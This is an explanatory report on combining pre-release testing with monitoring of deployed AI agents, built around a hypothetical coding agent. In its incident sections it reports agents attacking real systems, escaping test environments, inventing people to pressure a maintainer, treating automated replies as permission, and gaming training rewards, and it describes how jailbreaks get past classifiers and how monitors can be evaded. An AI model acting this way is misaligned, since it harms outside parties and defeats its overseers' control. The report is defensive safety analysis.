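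Blocking everything suspicious in real time also has drawbacks. Apollo estimates that Watcher's default settings add 3–5% to the cost of running an agent and 6–8% to the time it takes. A blocking monitor also has to assess an action within seconds, before its consequences are known. A slower review can use a more expensive model and examine how the whole session turned out. For an agent with as much access as Tiller, the insurer would want both, with real-time blocking reserved for irreversible actions.

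### Four places to watch from

Whether someone notices a failure depends on their role. A developer, a customer, an outside researcher and a user may each see a different part of the same event.

| Vantage point | Can observe | Usually cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | Requests and answers from many customers | What happens next on a customer's machines |
| Customer's network | Files opened, logins used, servers contacted | Other customers' failures; the model's training |
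| Outside researchers with ordinary access | The product's response to their own inputs | Other people's sessions and the developer's logs |
| Users who report failures | Harm that they notice, even away from the computer | The technical cause; harm that nobody notices |

The developer's great advantage is the number of sessions it sees. The version of Tiller that breaks in once in every 100,000 sessions would produce about 1,000 cases a day for its developer to find, while an insurer that runs 10,000 sessions a year would expect one case in ten years. The developer can also notice when the same attack appears in many places. Williams and Scurrell cite the security company CrowdStrike's finding that attackers fed malicious prompts to working AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025. Each victim could investigate its own case, while a developer that served many of them could spot the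 same text recurring.

But the developer may not know whether one of Tiller's commands worked, or whether the insurer had allowed it. It may know even less if another company has built Tiller into its own product. Rao and colleagues quote earlier research which found that developers don't know how others use their models unless the companies deploying them monitor that use and share what they learn. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to monitor, and the developer can't take them back.

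The insurer knows what it has allowed, but it can miss a lot. Participants in NIST's workshops described logs scattered across many machines and employees who use AI through personal accounts that their employer can't monitor. If one of the insurer's programmers pasted the claims software's code into a personal chatbot account, a monitor attached to Tiller would have no record of it.

Outside researchers with ordinary access write their own inputs, so they are mostly testing rather than monitoring, but they test the product that people actually use. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* notes that people can often discover flaws only once a model is live and millions are using it. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* lists jailbreaks, biased answers and privacy leaks among the failures that internal teams miss and independent researchers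 find. A researcher who finds a way to make Tiller reveal passwords has shown that it is possible, but would need the developer's data to learn how many customers it has happened to.

Some developers have begun to share a little of it. Anthropic ran a pilot in which outside researchers, including METR, received results about real conversations from April and May 2026. METR's sample covered the weeks before and after the release of a Claude model, so that it could compare how people used Claude Code. The pilot left out customers on Team and Enterprise plans and those who connect to the model through their own software, which would exclude a company like the insurer. Anthropic paid for its side of the work and reviewed all the results before sharing them, partly to protect users' privacy. The researchers had far more than ordinary access, but they still depended on Anthropic for what they received.

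### When users report a failure

Users may be the first to learn of harm that leaves no trace in a log. Suppressed claims or a wrong medical answer can look like normal text until someone is harmed. Williams and Scurrell point to harms that build up over months, such as a teenager's growing dependence on a companion chatbot. A single conversation might look harmless to a monitor, while a parent notices that the child has stopped seeing friends.

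But people who find a failure often don't know where to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security agencies and public databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. The systems asked between seven and 53 questions. To identify the model, most asked only for its name, although a developer may also need to know the version, the product and how the user accessed the model. Developers rarely passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

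This is a particular problem for AI because, as Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains, a flaw in one model can recur in dozens of products built on the same technology. If an insurance programmer told only the insurer's help desk that Tiller had used an old password, a hospital running an agent based on the same model would not find out.

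FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, is an open-source system that tries to fix this. Longpre and colleagues designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. Users first indicate whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, they get guidance on contacting the proper authorities instead of submitting the report through FLARE-AI, because even possessing such evidence can be illegal. The other answers determine which questions follow. Six are compulsory, and users can fill in up to 30 fields to give more detail.

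The user then gets a report in a standard format that other software can read. They can keep it or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. The system suggests suitable recipients based on the products involved, and by default it keeps no copy of the report. In Tiller's case, the programmer could fill in one form and send the report to Tiller's developer, to the company that made the underlying model and to a public incident database.

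Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, though it may well make reporting easier. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, which helped remove confusing questions. Most of the organisations consulted were in North America and Europe. The system doesn't format reports for regulators, so companies can't use it to meet a legal duty to report incidents.

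Even with a perfect form, reports would not measure how often something goes wrong. A rise from 10 reports a month to 50 could mean that Tiller got worse, that it gained customers, or that a newspaper wrote about it. Rao and colleagues relay a similar concern about feedback surveys, which most users ignore and which unhappy users are more likely to answer. Calculating a rate also requires the number of sessions, which usually only the developer has.

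### What NIST found missing

Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 250 participants, and on 87 papers. They found no trusted standards for monitoring a deployed AI system. Participants didn't know whether anyone had assessed the monitoring tools on sale. A customer choosing between two products like Watcher would therefore have to rely mainly on the vendors' own tests, which may use different scales and cover different failures.

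They also found a shortage of reliable answers to check a monitor's judgements against. In ordinary use, the correct answer may come late, be expensive to establish or never come. An expert might need an hour to decide whether one of Tiller's logins was legitimate, so checking 10,000 of them would take several people working full-time for a year. Without such checks, it's hard to tell whether fewer alarms mean that Tiller has improved or that the monitor has become worse.

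Other obstacles are more financial and organisational. Monitoring agents on long tasks is expensive, and many companies lack people who can do it. Logs may contain personal data or trade secrets that a company cannot share freely, and companies have little incentive to publicise their own incidents. Participants also disagreed about basic matters, such as who should do the monitoring and whether "continuous" monitoring has to be continuous.

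These findings collect experts' concerns, so they are better evidence of what practitioners find difficult than of how often monitoring fails. They also predate the incidents of 2026, in which agents attacked real organisations. Since then, tools that review an agent's actions in real time have become easier to buy, but Apollo's published figures still come from a vendor testing its own product, which is what worried the workshop participants.

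Capable models may also evade monitors, so a month without alarms could mean either that Tiller behaved well or that the monitor missed its misbehaviour.

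## When a second check complements the first, and when it replaces it

Neither testing nor monitoring would catch everything Tiller does wrong, so the insurer needs to know whether the failures that get past the testers would also get past the monitor. One check can complement another by catching failures the other misses or by making the other work better. A check can do one of these without doing the second. If the insurer never shares the monitor's records, the monitor can still catch what the testers missed, but it can't help them improve their tests. A monitor that always raises the alarm too late can still give testers good material for their next test.

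### Failures that escape both checks

Suppose Tiller can fail in 100 ways. Testing misses 20 of them, and monitoring on its own would miss 30. If the misses are independent, a failure that got past the testers is no harder for the monitor to catch than any other. The monitor then misses 30% of the 20, so six failures escape both checks.

But the misses may not be independent. If the monitor catches all 20 failures that the testers missed, none escape. If all 20 are among the 30 that the monitor misses, they all escape, and the insurer has paid for a monitor that adds nothing to the testing. The monitor misses 30% of failures in both cases, so the insurer can't use that figure to work out which case it is in. It would need to know how many of the testers' misses the monitor can catch, and nobody has a list of those misses.

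Even a partial overlap in what testing and monitoring miss lets many more failures escape both. Suppose ten of the 100 failures leave no sign in anything that testers or monitors read, and the misses are independent among the other 90. Testing misses ten of those 90 and monitoring misses 20, so about two escape both. With the first ten, about 12 escape, twice as many as if all the misses were independent.

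Two checks are likely to miss the same failures if they rely on the same evidence. Testers and monitors often both read the agent's actions and working notes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical to have one advanced AI agent review another's actions and reasoning. It also warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If Tiller's notes stopped reflecting what it was doing, they would mislead both the testers and the insurer's monitor.

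The two checks may also run on the same model. In experiments by AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 agreed that attacking a target would be harmful, then attacked it anyway, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). It justified the attack by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. If the testers' automated grader and the insurer's monitor both used a model prone to the same reasoning, both might wrongly treat the attack as harmless.

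A shared supplier can cause the same problem. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that their models had reached real systems from test environments run by Irregular, a private evaluator. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Irregular later traced the incidents its customers disclosed to the same fault in one evaluation scenario. The environment was supposed to be isolated but could reach the internet. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that the company's staff had believed no real company shared the name of the fictional one in the exercise, but the name matched a real domain. A customer of either developer who was reassured that both rivals had tested their models would have been relying partly on one faulty set-up.

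The targets' own monitoring didn't make up for it. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed.

### A toy model of testing and monitoring

Testers' findings can also improve the monitor, which changes how much the monitor is worth. A toy model with made-up numbers shows how.

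The share of failures that testing catches and the developer then fixes is *a*. With no testing, the monitor catches only 10% of failures, because nobody knows what to look for. As testing improves, the monitor catches a larger share of the remaining failures, equal to 0.1 + 0.5*a*. The monitor therefore catches an additional (1 − *a*)(0.1 + 0.5*a*) of all failures.

| Caught by testing | Share of the rest that the monitor catches | Monitor's gain | Caught in total |
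|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 16% | 36% |
| 40% | 30% | 18% | 58% |
| 60% | 40% | 16% | 76% |
| 80% | 50% | 10% | 90% |

For each extra percentage point of failures that testing catches, the monitor gets half a point better at catching the rest, but it has fewer left to catch. With almost no testing, the improvement outweighs the loss, because it applies to nearly all failures and the monitor would have caught only a tenth of those that extra testing removes. When testing catches 80% of failures, the loss is larger, because the improvement applies to only a fifth of failures and the monitor would have caught half of those that extra testing removes. The two effects are equal when testing catches 40%.

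Economists call two things complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. In this model, testing and monitoring are complements until testing catches 40% of failures, and substitutes after that. Beyond this point, better testing still increases the total benefit to customers, but it reduces how much monitoring adds.

The 40% comes from the made-up numbers. If testers shared almost nothing with the people who run the monitor, so that the monitor caught 0.1 + 0.1*a* of the remaining failures, its gain would shrink from the start. The model also treats all failures as equally harmful. A monitor that catches 10% of failures could be worth more than one that catches 18% if that 10% includes the leaks of medical records.

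The real values are unknown, but for unauthorised actions by agents, testing probably still makes monitoring more valuable, because what agents did in 2026 surprised even experienced testers.

### A test that needed a monitor

In July 2026, AISI compared an existing cyber range with a new one in 122 runs across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute left the agents connected to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

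On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent running Mythos 5 had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. It had also invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

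The full review found 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs. Nine were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5 (about one in five), and the tenth used GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are a poor guide to how often customers would see such behaviour, because the filters were off. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had also led the agent to treat the task as impossible without breaking the rules. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

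The behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI caught it with general network security and had no monitor built to follow the evaluation as it ran. Such a monitor would have protected outsiders sooner and could also have protected the results. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Calculations about a series of test runs usually assume the runs are independent, but these were not. A tester who didn't know this could see one agent succeed with another's help and count it as two separate successes.

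The checks that limited the damage had little in common. The network monitor picked up unusual traffic, the maintainer read the proposed code, and a member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. None of these checks relied on the agent's working notes, so a misleading note could not have made all three fail. But AISI acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

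Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the agents' behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express. If this is right, a government body was testing one of the world's most capable models without the kind of monitoring that its developer used internally.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October, it had tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring, and could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Mathur reports that when AISI later ran the Zero Energy tests, it kept the internet off. This protects outsiders but removes a resource that real attackers have. If a monitor could reliably stop an agent before it contacted an outsider, testers could restore some internet access and make the tests more realistic.

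### From incident to test and back

By September, AISI had based a new test on that summer's incidents. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, it checked whether the model would also attack targets outside the exercise. AISI ran the test in Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the agent's whole environment, so no action could reach a real person (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

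GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets by corrupting software they trust, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Some attacks continued even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local machines were in scope. Without the earlier incidents, the testers might not have thought to check whether a model would invent people to argue with a security reviewer.

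The results also gave people who run monitors a new behaviour to look for. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it recognised in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The insurer could have its monitor hold any risky action that Tiller attempts after an automated reply. Few people would have written that rule without seeing the test.

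Tests can also show how quickly a monitor has to work. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4, according to Help Net Security. A security team that reviewed its alerts once a day would probably have had a chance to stop the older model, but might have been too late to stop the newer one. The network had no human defenders, who might have slowed the models down. The National Cyber Security Centre still considered the results serious enough to tell British organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

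OpenAI tested its monitoring by replaying the agents' recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack with its new safeguards in place, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents' escape, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew how the attack had gone when it expanded its monitoring. A September incident is better evidence because OpenAI hadn't seen it before. During training, a model used a faulty network setting to reach the internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

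If testers and monitors share cases, they may come to look for the same things. Suppose they pool everything they know about past incidents, and testing then misses 15% of failures instead of 20%, while monitoring misses 15% instead of 30%. Each check has improved, but if both now miss the same failures, 15% escape, compared with 6% when the misses were independent. Testers and monitors should therefore spend only part of their effort on past cases. AISI calls detecting new kinds of failure an urgent and open technical question.

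Testers are also slow to learn from each other's incidents. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* questions why AISI was running internet-connected agents without better real-time monitoring four days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. This may be a little harsh, since AISI had less than a week to react, but it shows that publishing an incident isn't enough to change what other testers do.

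A common format for incident records might help. On 16 October, three US agencies published voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident" as a significant action, by a highly capable agent, that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight without anyone telling it to. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, argues that organisations should also record near misses in a standard way, with each record covering the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and its effects. A tester could rebuild a scenario from such a record, which is hard to do from a press release.

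### Test results with an expiry condition

A monitor can make a test more valuable just by checking whether the test result still applies, even if it recognises no harmful behaviour. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model, and the kinds of change that would require a new evaluation. After such a change, the finding would be flagged or downgraded until someone had reviewed it.

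For Tiller, a finding might read: "Version 3.2, with no internet access and a login limited to the claims server, did not use stray passwords in 10,000 runs." If one of the insurer's programmers gave Tiller internet access to fetch a software library, the monitor would report that the finding no longer covered the insurer's system. Comparing settings with a list is much easier than judging whether an agent's behaviour is suspicious, and it would produce few false alarms.

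It could still make results expire faster than anyone can replace them. Suppose Tiller's developer releases an update every week and a proper evaluation takes the 20 business days that AEF-1 describes as often necessary. By the time the testers finished, the developer would have released about four more updates. The conditions therefore have to ignore minor changes, but nobody knows in advance which changes are minor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a new assessment, and that an AI system's behaviour can shift subtly or gradually.

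Similar rules already work in other industries. Organisations with information security certificates must maintain their controls continuously, and an aviation company that no longer meets the requirements because its activities have changed must apply to amend its approval. Both kinds of organisation usually change more slowly than an AI product.

A test result can also be wrong from the start. SC Media gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator that discovers, three months after a test, that it had set up the environment incorrectly. Unless the evaluator kept a record of the version and configuration behind each run, it can't tell customers which results to discard. The same record would let a monitor check whether the test conditions still hold.

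### The RotaShield vaccine

Medicine has a well-documented case in which testing and monitoring improved each other. The vaccine RotaShield protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. In trials before approval, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a dangerous condition in which part of the bowel slides into another part, compared with one of 4,633 infants in the comparison group. The difference could easily have been due to chance, and the US Food and Drug Administration licensed the vaccine in August 1998. But the manufacturer listed the condition as a possible side effect, and official advisers asked for monitoring.

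By early July 1999, the national system for reporting vaccine side effects had received 15 reports of intussusception in infants given the rotavirus vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended suspending the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. The reports alone couldn't show whether the vaccine was the cause, because some infants develop the condition without any vaccine. Trudy Murphy and colleagues (2001), in *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine*, therefore compared 429 infants who had the condition with 1,763 who did not. They estimated that the vaccine caused one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. At that rate, the original trials would have included only one or two extra cases.

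The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, responded with trials of more than 60,000 infants each. Neither trial found an increased risk, but monitoring of many more infants after approval did. The CDC puts that risk at between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000, far smaller than RotaShield's. So the early trials suggested what to monitor, the monitoring led to much larger trials, and later monitoring found a risk that those trials had missed.

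Williams and Scurrell consider the surveillance of medicines after approval the closest precedent for tracking AI's harms to people at different stages of life. The comparison works for rare harms but fails in other ways. Tiller may change every week, whereas the vaccine RotaShield was the same substance in trials and in the clinic. A model may also recognise a test and respond differently, which an infant's bowel does not do in a trial. Doctors independent of the manufacturer diagnosed RotaShield's side effect and could report it, but the only evidence of a failure by Tiller may be in logs that its developer owns. CAISSI has no power over models comparable to the Food and Drug Administration's power to refuse to license a vaccine.

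AI testers do have one advantage, which is speed. AISI took about two months to turn an incident into a new test. The larger vaccine trials took years, and American infants had no rotavirus vaccine from October 1999 until February 2006.

### Can one check become an excuse to weaken the other?

A critic might object that this assumes people will keep both checks. Tiller's developer may release it after less testing because it has a monitor, and the insurer may decide that monitoring isn't worth the money because a government has already tested it. Each decision could look reasonable to the person making it and still leave the public less safe than one good check would have.

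In the toy model, adding a monitor can make a product more dangerous if the developer cuts back on testing. Suppose testing alone catches 40% of failures, and the developer adds a monitor but halves its testing, so that testing catches only 20%. The two checks together then catch 36%. Testing can fall to about 23% before the two checks together catch fewer failures than the original testing did. If the monitor instead caught a fixed 30% of the failures that testing missed, testing could fall to about 14%. Cutting tests therefore does more harm when the monitor depends on what they find.

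Something like this happened at AISI before its July incident, though without any cynicism. The institute hadn't told its agents to stay away from real people, partly because it trusted their safety training and it had previously been unclear that models with such training also needed the instruction. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

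The political evidence is weaker. In late September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a document promising to monitor their systems and work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. According to NPR, the document was also a sign that there would be no government regulation for now. Critics could fairly say that voluntary checks were being used in place of legal ones, but the document doesn't show that the government would have regulated the companies without these promises.

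Some evidence also counts against the objection. Reports of side effects from RotaShield led to larger trials, and AISI responded to its incident by pausing some tests and improving both its tests and its monitoring. Anthropic said its own systems would have caught Mythos 5's behaviour, but still investigated the underlying fault in the model. These were all reactions to widely publicised failures, though. Organisations will probably be more tempted to save money on one of the checks when nothing has gone wrong for a year.

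Economists have studied a similar choice between safety rules, which apply before any harm, and liability, which makes the person responsible pay afterwards. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows why either may fall short. Liability may fall short because a company may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes, or may never be sued. Safety rules may fall short because a regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company is, so a single rule will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

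Suppose Tiller's developer is worth $1 billion and there is a 1% chance that Tiller will cause $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so it expects to pay only $10 million. It would refuse to spend $50 million on tests that removed the risk entirely, although the tests would be well worth it to everyone else. A rule requiring the tests would fix this.

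Companies often can't predict how much care a court will expect of them, so some take too little. Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson (1990) found in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that a safety rule can correct this, which makes the rule and liability complements. But they also found that a rule used alongside liability should be less strict than a rule used alone, and Shavell reached a similar conclusion in his model.

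So relaxing one safeguard because another exists isn't always a mistake. The economic argument for doing so holds only if the other safeguard works and the first is relaxed no further than the other justifies. It also applies only partly to monitoring, because a monitor doesn't make anyone pay. The developer has less reason to test if the insurer buys the monitor and bears the loss when the monitor fails, but more reason if the monitor's records help victims prove what Tiller did, because the developer is then more likely to have to pay.

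Any cut in testing should therefore depend on the type of failure. If monitoring and customer complaints reliably reveal that Tiller writes slow code, the developer can safely spend less on testing for it, because programmers can fix slow code later. The developer should not cut its tests for leaks of medical records just because the monitor reliably catches them, since the insurer can't get the records back if it misses one.

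## Dividing the work between the developer and safeguards at the interface

Any programmer can fix slow code, but some failures need a repair that only one party can make. Four things help to decide who should do which job: who can change the model's weights, who knows the setting in which it works, who can act quickly enough, and who can remove the cause of a failure instead of blocking its effects. For Tiller, they suggest this division:

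| Task | Who should lead | What others can add |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a dangerous tendency | Developer | Evaluators and customers send examples |
| Limiting a dangerous capability | Developer | Governments identify which capabilities matter most |
| Containing agents | Whoever runs the machines | Outside testers try to break out |
| Refusing misuse | Developer | Likely targets protect themselves |
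| Checking permissions | Customer | Vendors supply tools; the developer lets them see each action |
| Noticing harm to a user | Customer, or people close to the user | The developer looks for patterns across many users |

### Jobs that need the weights

Suppose Tiller has learned to use any password it finds. The insurer can hide its passwords and block suspicious logins, but Tiller will keep trying. Only someone who can retrain the model can remove the habit. The developer also has the best evidence of where the habit came from, because customers' logs don't show what was rewarded in training. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed their training and found that the training had sometimes rewarded this sort of behaviour. For example, one agent was asked to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up, copied the hidden program into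 its answer and earned a reward.

Retraining isn't a permanent fix. The Frontier Model Forum notes that current safety training changes surface behaviour without changing the underlying abilities, and that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it. The developer also has to check that Tiller has stopped using passwords in situations beyond the ones customers reported.

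Limiting what a model can do is harder than changing how it tends to behave. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or try to remove the knowledge from a trained model. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that a small amount of further training may restore the removed knowledge, and that filtering takes out useful knowledge too. The insurer wants Tiller to find security flaws in the claims software, and a criminal would want the same. Developers can instead verify their users and give some of them fuller access. As of mid-2025, the Forum's members relied more on controls of this kind, applied after release, because they could implement and assess them more reliably.

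### Jobs that need knowledge of the setting

Whoever runs the machines should contain the agent. That is the developer during training and the insurer on its own network, where the insurer can give Tiller a separate login, block its access to payroll and cut off its internet access.

The insurer should also decide what Tiller may do, because the right answer depends on facts that aren't in the model. Palmer, Potter and colleagues, in *Biosecure-LLM Framework*, give the example of salary data that only the personnel department may see. Even a perfectly trained model can't follow this rule unless someone tells it who is asking. Raconteur points out that AISI, the government's testing body, doesn't assess how a model will affect a particular organisation or industry, or advise on how to deploy it safely. But the insurer still needs some help from the developer, because a monitor can only block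 actions that the agent's software lets it see in time.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* argues that a model cannot reliably refuse misuse because it lacks the context to judge whether a request is harmful. It will therefore refuse some harmless requests and help with some harmful ones. For example, the same message asking staff to reset their passwords could be routine or fraudulent. The essay recommends defences where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of malicious links.

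This argument is convincing for fraudulent emails but less so for biological weapons. Some later defences exist, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, but a failure could be catastrophic, so the developer should refuse these requests as well. The developer can also connect requests that come from several accounts and might look innocent alone.

The business deploying the model, or the people close to a user, will usually notice harm to that user first. With a companion chatbot, there may be no business between the developer and the user, so noticing harm may fall to the family. The developer can help by comparing thousands of long conversations to find a pattern that no single family could see.

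### The case for a layer that the developer does not run

Palmer and colleagues want regulators, government agencies or trusted third parties to control the filters around a model. Their proposed system, Biosecure-LLM, works like a firewall. One layer checks each request, along with any documents retrieved to answer it, against rules such as official lists of dangerous organisms. Another checks the answer and can replace passages that give practical instructions. The system records each intervention, and the rule that triggered it, in a log designed to reveal tampering.

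They argue that a developer should not control these filters because it has too much interest in selling its product. Safeguards use computing power, slow down answers and may block work that customers would pay for, so the company is always under pressure to relax them. The company could also use them for its own commercial ends. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to secretly give worse answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing advanced language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* inferred that Anthropic was worried about rivals using Claude to build competing models. After an outcry, the company said it would openly switch such users to a less capable model instead.

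An independent operator of safeguards usually has less information than the developer. It can see text and actions, while the developer can also examine the model's internal activity. Palmer and colleagues compare AI companies to drug companies, which can't approve their own drugs, and to trading firms, which can't regulate themselves. These comparisons support having an independent inspector more than having an independent operator of every filter, because drug regulators don't dispense the drugs, and financial regulators set standards, conduct audits and impose penalties without processing every trade.

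A separate layer could also catch more if its design differed from the model's. The developer's own layer may not differ much. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic safeguard in which a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 classified text as harmful or harmless to guard Claude Opus 4. An outside vendor could build its monitor on another company's model, but it could also use the same model it is supposed to monitor. The insurer should therefore ask which model a monitor uses before treating it as an independent check.

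Another argument for an outer layer is that people can change it without retraining the model. The US government restricted Fable 5 on 12 June after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. *Fable is Back*, by the blogger Alberto, reports that Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that blocks this method, and that Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A classifier may not need retraining either. Fortune (2025) describes OpenAI tools that read a written policy, so a company can change its rules by editing the text.

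This is a good argument for having an outer layer, but not for taking that layer away from the developer, since the developer itself made the change to Fable 5. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the first version of Anthropic's system, also lists easy updating as one of the system's advantages.

The repair to Fable 5 also left the cause in place, because the new classifier blocked the requests but the model could still find the vulnerabilities. Blocking requests is reasonable if the problem is a person asking for something harmful. But if the agent itself keeps trying to do something harmful, its next attempt may look different enough to get past the classifier.

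Local rules are a better reason for a separate layer. A hospital, a bank and an insurer have different rules about who may see a record, and no developer can keep up with all of them. If the insurer ran its own permission checks, it could replace Tiller with a competitor's agent and keep the same rules.

But each layer adds cost and sometimes refuses harmless work. If the developer's filter and the insurer's each wrongly stopped one request in 1,000, and they rarely stopped the same ones, together they would wrongly stop about two in 1,000. Anthropic's classifiers give some idea of how large both effects are in practice.

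### What Anthropic's classifiers cost

In the first version, one classifier read the user's request and another read Claude's answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. Attackers could exploit the separation between the two classifiers, for example by telling Claude to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't read the request.

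Cunningham and colleagues therefore had one classifier read both sides of the conversation together. This caught more attacks but took about 50% more computation than the first version. To reduce this, they first tried having a smaller classifier screen everything and send about 10% of the traffic to a larger one. In the final version, a probe does the first screening. It uses learned weights to add up numbers that Claude computes internally as it processes each word or part of a word, then converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Claude has already computed these numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over neighbouring words so that one odd word would not get a whole answer flagged.

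The final version requires about 1% more computation. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of requests. If Tiller handled 100 million harmless requests a day, it would wrongly refuse 50,000 of them at this rate, compared with 380,000 at the old rate.

An outside company probably couldn't keep the extra compute this low, because it wouldn't have access to Claude's internal activations. The version without probes needed about eight times as much extra compute, roughly 8% instead of 1%. Anthropic also found that the probes and the external classifiers each caught things the other missed, so in this case one of the best complements to an external classifier was a check that only someone running the model could add.

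To test each version, Anthropic had people try to make Claude answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as "high-risk" if it got Claude to answer more than five of them in at least half as much detail as a model without safeguards.

| Version | Queries by testers | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
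| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two stages, without probes | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Two stages, with probes | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The final version has the best record, but one jailbreak is very little evidence. At the first version's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and the rewards for testers also changed between some of the tests. Expert testers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, for the version without probes. They needed automated tools and considerable effort. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the final version when Anthropic published the results.

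Even a successful jailbreak may give an attacker worse answers. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

These figures are for weapons that few customers have any reason to ask about. Filtering a coding agent for hacking is harder, because finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it. Filters can also become much stricter when the model behind them is more dangerous. Fable 5 had the same hacking abilities as Mythos, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. According to Understanding AI, the question "What is protein?" made Fable 5 hand over to a weaker model the day after the announcement. Anthropic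 later fixed this case, but Alberto quotes it as admitting that the safeguards still block some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous.

### Open-weight models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the filters out or train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model before releasing it, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that users can put the knowledge back through further training or include it in a prompt.

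How much this matters depends on who runs the model. If the insurer downloaded an open-weight model and used it as a coding agent, it would have good reason to keep its permission checks, and they would work as well as they do with Tiller. It could also train probes on the model's internal activations, which it can't do with Tiller. A criminal would run the same model without any checks, so an outer layer on an open-weight model can protect its operator from accidents but can't protect the public from an operator who intends harm.

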